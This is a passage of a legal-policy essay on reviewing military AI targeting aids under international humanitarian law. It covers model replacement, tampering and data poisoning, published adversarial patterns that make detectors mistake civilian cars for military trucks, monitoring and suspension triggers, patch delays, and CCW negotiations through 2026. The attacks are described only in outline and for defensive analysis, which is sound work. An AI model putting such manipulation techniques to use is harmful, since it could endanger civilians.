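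Replacing the language model in an aid that summarises intelligence is a material change in nearly every case, even if the screen looks the same and the new model scores better on ordinary tests, because the reviewer's evidence about planted instructions and omitted civilians concerned the old model. Similarly, *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation AWARE Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Welch, 2024) describes a US Senate bill that would require a new risk assessment of AI systems that directly support weapons or targeting, both every year and after any update to the underlying model. The assessment would cover cyber security and the risk of civilian harm, but it wouldn't be a legal review.

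**Evidence of tampering** calls for action before anyone settles what "new" means. If an intruder altered the model file after approval, the force is no longer using the aid that the reviewers examined. Restoring the approved file may be enough if the engineers have closed the route the intruder used. If someone poisoned the training data before approval, the approved file is already compromised, so restoring it won't help. The reviewers then have to start again because their evidence was wrong. In both cases, staff should recheck any targets the aid has already listed.

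### When only knowledge has changed

Suppose a force uses an aid built on a public detector, and researchers publish a printable pattern that makes that family of detectors misidentify civilian cars as military trucks. The aid has not changed, but the enemy now has instructions for causing this error.

Article 36 probably doesn't require a new review. The aid isn't new, and nobody has modified it or put it to a different use. Buchan accepts one exception for unchanged weapons: a state must review them again when its legal obligations change. One could argue that a published attack also makes the earlier review out of date, because the attack changes the circumstances in which using the aid would be unlawful.

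A published attack is only partly analogous to a new treaty. A new treaty definitely changes the rules a reviewer has to apply, but a published attack may not work on the aid at all. Researchers also publish attacks constantly, while new treaties are rare, so a duty to repeat the whole review after every paper would be close to the continuous review that Buchan rejects.

The reviewers' assumptions are a better starting point. If they approved the aid assuming that the enemy had no practical way to make civilian cars look military, the approval no longer covers the situation once such a method exists. This argument holds only if the reviewers recorded the threat they assumed. Participants in the 2023 Sydney meeting thought such information would also help users see when another review is due.

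Article 57 requires officers who know about the pattern to take it into account when they verify targets, whether or not the aid is new. But an engineer at the ministry is more likely to read the research than an officer planning a strike is. Common Article 1 helps here, since a state that makes reasonable efforts to ensure respect for IHL would test the attack and warn its forces. Article 36 probably applies again only if the ministry then makes a material change to the aid.

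### Triggers, monitoring and suspension

A state can avoid arguing about "new" in the middle of a war by listing the events that reopen an approval when it grants one. For a targeting aid, these might be:

- a new theatre, type of target or connection to a weapon;
- a new underlying model or source of training data;
- a rise above an agreed limit in the share of civilian objects that the aid marks as military;
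- a credible new attack on the same family of models;
- a model file that doesn't match its digital signature.

The supplier often learns about these events first. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe the contract as a critical stage because it determines what the supplier must deliver and prove. In the contract, the ministry could require a record of each change and test results with every release. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, written by a barrister for defence companies, argues that change logs let a state repeat its review quickly. The author is advertising legal services, but the point is sound, because without a log the reviewer has to treat the whole system as changed.

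Monitoring can also show that something is wrong in the field. In the earlier worked example, an aid makes 2,000 nominations a month. Without interference, 2 per cent are wrong and analysts catch 70 per cent of the errors, so they reject about 28 nominations a month. If an enemy then causes 40 wrongful nominations and analysts catch 70 per cent of those too, rejections rise to about 55, an increase that a supervisor should notice.

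However, if the analysts use the same falsified data as the aid, rejections stay at about 27 a month and the analysts approve all 40 of those wrongful nominations. A steady rejection rate is therefore reassuring only if the analysts have independent data. The force should also regularly check a sample of approved targets against another source.

Someone on every shift needs the authority to suspend the aid without asking the ministry first. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents, which act without human approval of each step. It argues, mainly from civil negligence law, that no responsible official could authorise an agent without a way to revoke its authority. A targeting aid is less independent, but it can still make hundreds of bad recommendations before headquarters answers a request to suspend it.

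Suspending an aid should be easier than restoring it, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a strike on civilians. But an enemy that learns the triggers could set them off to deprive the force of its aid. The force can reduce this risk by keeping the exact limits secret and suspending only the affected function. If a pattern causes the aid to misidentify cars, the aid may still be safe to use for finding warships.

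### The cost of delaying a patch

A slow legal review can leave a dangerous weakness in place. McKee and Colclough write that forces may need to update AI targeting systems within hours, and that the US Army's central review office can't keep up with changes at that speed. They propose three remedies:

1. Legal advisers in individual units write preliminary reviews, and more senior lawyers give final approval.
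2. The central office reviews the basic system, and lawyers in the theatre review later modifications.
3. A central board puts urgent cases first, with software that uses AI to screen and rank them.

Central review of the basic system with local review of changes looks the most suitable for targeting aids, because the central office can set the tests and limits in advance. A unit's legal adviser may lack the technical help to judge a retrained model. Using AI to screen changes would save time, but it could class a dangerous change as minor, so a person should check every change it puts in that category.

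How long to delay a patch for a check depends on the harm the delay would cause and the harm the check could prevent. In the worked example, the unprotected aid lets through 12 wrongful nominations a month and the hardened version lets through 1.5, so each day without the hardening allows about 0.35 more wrongful nominations. Suppose also that one patch in 20 has a serious fault, which causes 40 wrongful nominations before anyone finds it. All these numbers are invented.

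| Route for the patch | Extra wrongful nominations from waiting | Expected number from a faulty patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release immediately | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Two-day check that finds 80% of serious faults | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 30-day review that finds all of them | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |

The short check does best here, and the most thorough review does worst by a wide margin. A longer check could be worthwhile if patches were faulty more often or the weakness were less dangerous. The full review can still follow release, as long as the force is ready to withdraw the patch.

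The comparison assumes that the force keeps using the unpatched aid as before, but it may not have to. It could suspend nominations of trucks until the patch is ready, or check each nominated truck with a separate sensor. If either is feasible, Article 57 may well require it, and the commander can't justify wrongful strikes by blaming the lawyers for the delay. These measures have drawbacks, since staff who choose targets without the aid also make mistakes, and some military trucks will get away.

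An update that only helps the aid find disguised tanks needs different treatment. Delaying it doesn't directly endanger civilians, but soldiers could die in the meantime, so there is still good reason to hurry. Releasing it untested would put civilians at risk, so the force should first test it on a few hundred images of civilian vehicles, which might take an hour.

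## What have states agreed internationally about securing military AI?

No international agreement expressly requires states to protect a targeting aid from manipulation, although several non-binding texts refer to security or testing. The most detailed come from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that has 128 parties and whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Those talks concern autonomous weapons, so they leave out most software that only advises an officer. Separate declarations and UN resolutions cover such software, but in much less detail.

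### From the 2019 principles to the draft of December 2025

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", as well as the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. Hacking would include an intruder changing a target's coordinates, and data spoofing would include a false radio signal. Data spoofing might also include a pattern that makes a detector misidentify a truck, although the camera's data is then genuine and the model misinterprets it.

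The security principle is only a non-binding recommendation that states "consider" security. A ministry could discuss hacking at one meeting, buy an unprotected weapon, and still claim to have followed it. Principle (e) restates the duty to review new weapons, in line with each state's obligations. The two principles aren't linked, so a reviewer could follow (e) without asking for evidence about security.

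In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the mandate at the group's last session, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under the mandate, the group had to build on its earlier conclusions, so repealing the 2019 principles wasn't under consideration.

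The chair kept a working draft, and the version of 18 December 2025 is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (the initials stand for the expert group and for lethal autonomous weapon systems). It lists measures that states should take before deploying a weapon and, where applicable, throughout its life:

- legal reviews;
- reviews of changes that have a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects;
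- testing, including realistic simulations;
- guidance and training;
- steps against unintended bias, including in data sets, and against automation bias.

Cyber security isn't on the list. The draft recorded only wording that had provisional consensus in the group, so the omission doesn't prove that any state opposed a security clause. Several other clauses could apply indirectly to manipulation.

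| Clause in the December 2025 draft | How it could apply to manipulation | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with realistic simulations | Testers could play an enemy who tries to fool the weapon | It doesn't require them to |
| No use if the weapon's effects can't be anticipated and limited | An enemy who can redirect a weapon makes its effects hard to anticipate | It sets no measure of vulnerability |
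| Steps against unintended bias in data | A check for bias might turn up poisoned images | An attacker's bias is deliberate |
| Ability to deactivate the weapon in time | Operators could stop a compromised weapon | Somebody has to notice the problem first |
| Investigation of incidents | Investigators could discover that an enemy interfered | It applies after the harm |

The draft listed legal reviews among the things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations", although parties to Additional Protocol I are already legally obliged to conduct them. *Box IV* (2026), a March statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, recommended deleting "in addition to their legal obligations" and negotiating the text into a binding instrument.

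### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then, the verb in the paragraph on legal reviews had changed to "must". Hours before the adoption, Turkey listed that paragraph among those that used the word, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Turkey accepted the word on the understanding that it reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations.

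Although "must" is stronger than "should", it adds no duty under Turkey's interpretation. Members of Additional Protocol I already have to review their weapons, and Turkey and the United States, which haven't joined it, can argue that the paragraph requires nothing new of them.

In the debate on 2 September, Ukraine called legal review an "emerging standard of international law" that the text could help to develop, according to another United Nations transcript. It also pointed out that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some members have none. Turkey took the opposite view, stating that its acceptance of "must" did not acknowledge any settled customary rule. Because of that statement, the report is fairly weak evidence that customary law requires reviews.

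The threshold for reviewing a modified weapon also changed. The December draft referred to a "significant" impact, and delegations later objected to "substantial". Britain proposed "material" as the more familiar standard in legal review. When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, he said it used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous (United Nations transcript). The "material" standard is close to Buchan's test. Britain's preference for it suggests that Britain may apply its own broader rule less strictly than the wording implies. Under any of these thresholds, a weapon would not need a new review if it had not changed but researchers had since learned to fool it.

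The clause on testing could do more for security than the one on legal reviews. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted it to require "realistic" simulations, and Ukraine added that these must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. In a war, those circumstances would include jamming, decoys and painted vehicles. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other methods can sometimes establish how a weapon will perform. That is reasonable if the other method is a field exercise in which people try to deceive the weapon, rather than a measurement of its accuracy on clean images.

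States also argued over whether a weapon's outputs should be "traceable". Britain said the term normally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. It could accept the word but thought "explainability" alone would be clearer. However, explainability alone could leave out information that matters for security. An explanation might show that a detector classified a car as a tank because of a sticker, but not who supplied the training images that taught it to make that mistake.

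The December draft stated that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that they can't use lawfully, except for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would water down existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The deletion could weaken the consequences of a failed review. If a weapon fails because an enemy could turn it against civilians, the text now does less to stop a state from buying it.

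At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair summarised the adopted elements. He listed a characterisation of autonomous weapons, the application of IHL, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but didn't mention cyber security. His summary was short, so the report could still refer to cyber security, perhaps among the measures to reduce risk. Such a reference wouldn't be binding, because the report only recommends that states consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions.

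### Two more years of talks

The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Treaty supporters thought they had enough to start negotiating. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the expert group's report didn't fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states backed the elements as a basis for negotiations, and Brazil had argued for this on behalf of 42 countries a year earlier. The ICRC (2026) had also published a working paper in August on what a binding instrument should contain.

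The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, says around 100 countries supported them. Stop Killer Robots counted 98, including states that were only open to negotiating.

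The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Israel also opposed binding rules. Russia maintained that existing IHL covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting, it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Turkey had said in September that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. China and Britain were less categorical. China supported developing rules for new technologies through a mandate everyone could accept, and Britain wanted to keep the work within the CCW and preserve the consensus.

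The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the talks from the viewpoint of a treaty supporter. Around two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and states would only "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

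A clause on cyber security might be easier to adopt by consensus than a prohibition. States adopted the 2019 principle under the same consensus rule, and every armed force wants its own weapons to resist hacking. States would probably disagree more about a clause that made evidence of security part of the legal review, since it would affect what they could buy.

### Texts that cover decision-support systems

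The Geneva text does not cover most targeting aids, because a person decides whether to act on their output. The chair recorded that coverage depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended, so the text might still cover an aid that can also fire a weapon without human intervention. States have made only political commitments about ordinary aids.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the closest states have come to agreeing on a security requirement for military AI. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Its description of AI includes software that generates recommendations, and the US State Department says the declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons.

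Under the declaration, endorsing states should subject the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" throughout its life, and take steps "such as legal reviews" to ensure that they use it lawfully. The declaration thus applies both security testing and legal review to targeting aids, which the Geneva texts don't. But it isn't legally binding, and it doesn't define security. A state could thoroughly test a targeting aid's passwords, never test whether a painted truck fools it, and still claim to have met the commitment. The words "such as" also let a state choose another step instead of a legal review.

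The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have a similarly wide scope. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China declined to. The blueprint calls for safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences, and for security measures to keep irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful military AI. Preventing such actors from acquiring a model helps, but it does not stop an enemy who can deceive the model without having a copy.

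Support for the REAIM process then fell. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. The document encourages risk assessments and robust testing, but it isn't binding either.

The UN General Assembly, which has wider participation, adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. A further resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Both resolutions are recommendations, and the 2024 one doesn't call on states to test their systems against manipulation.

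| Text | Does it cover targeting aids? | Commitment on security | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles (2019) | Generally not | Consider cyber security against hacking or data spoofing | No |
| CCW draft elements (December 2025) | Generally not | None by name, but realistic testing | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Rigorous testing of security throughout a system's life | No |
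| REAIM blueprint (2024) | Yes | Safeguards against malfunctions, and measures against unauthorised acquisition | No |
| General Assembly resolution (2024) | Yes | No specific one | No |

### Would exchanging review practice help?

The December 2025 draft encouraged states to voluntarily exchange their practices on legal reviews, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial restrictions on proprietary information. Britain told the group that this exchange was the real value of the paragraph, because it could build international confidence in the standards that reviewers apply. The proposal is fairly modest for parties to Additional Protocol I, since Article 84 already requires them to share their procedures.

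States already exchange some information about reviewing autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper in which Australia reported on its expert meetings on the subject. Such meetings could help a small ministry that has never reviewed an AI system. They could also spread poor review practices if participants compared their committees and forms but never discussed how to test whether a model can withstand enemy attack.

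States give two main reasons for withholding information. One is national security, since a published weakness would help an enemy. The other is commercial, and Turkey insisted that nothing in the September report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A state may also keep a flaw secret because it hopes to use it against an opponent whose system was built from the same public model, though it is less likely to say so.

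These are good reasons to protect particular findings, but total secrecy has risks too. If five allies build targeting aids on the same public detector, a pattern that makes one ally's aid mark civilian cars as military may well work on the other four. Until that ally warns the others, they can't tell their officers to look out for it.

The number of recipients makes a large difference. Suppose each government that receives a warning has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of $n$ governments leaks it is

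$$1-0.98^n$$

If each state independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a shared vulnerability, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent among five allies and about 92 per cent among the 127 other members of the CCW. The 2 per cent is invented, but for any small risk of a leak, the overall chance rises with the number of states. It makes sense to share vulnerabilities quickly within a small alliance and to share only methods with everyone else.

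States could agree on a useful test method without revealing any weakness in their systems. For example, they could agree that testers should try printed patterns on civilian vehicles from several heights and count how often the system marks those vehicles as military. Each state would test its own systems and keep the results. Turkey's conditions wouldn't prevent this, since nobody would have to hand over code or data.

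Other states would still have to trust that the tests happened, and a government could describe a good procedure that it never follows. Allies could reduce this problem by sending observers to each other's tests, as long as the host was willing to let them see a test fail.
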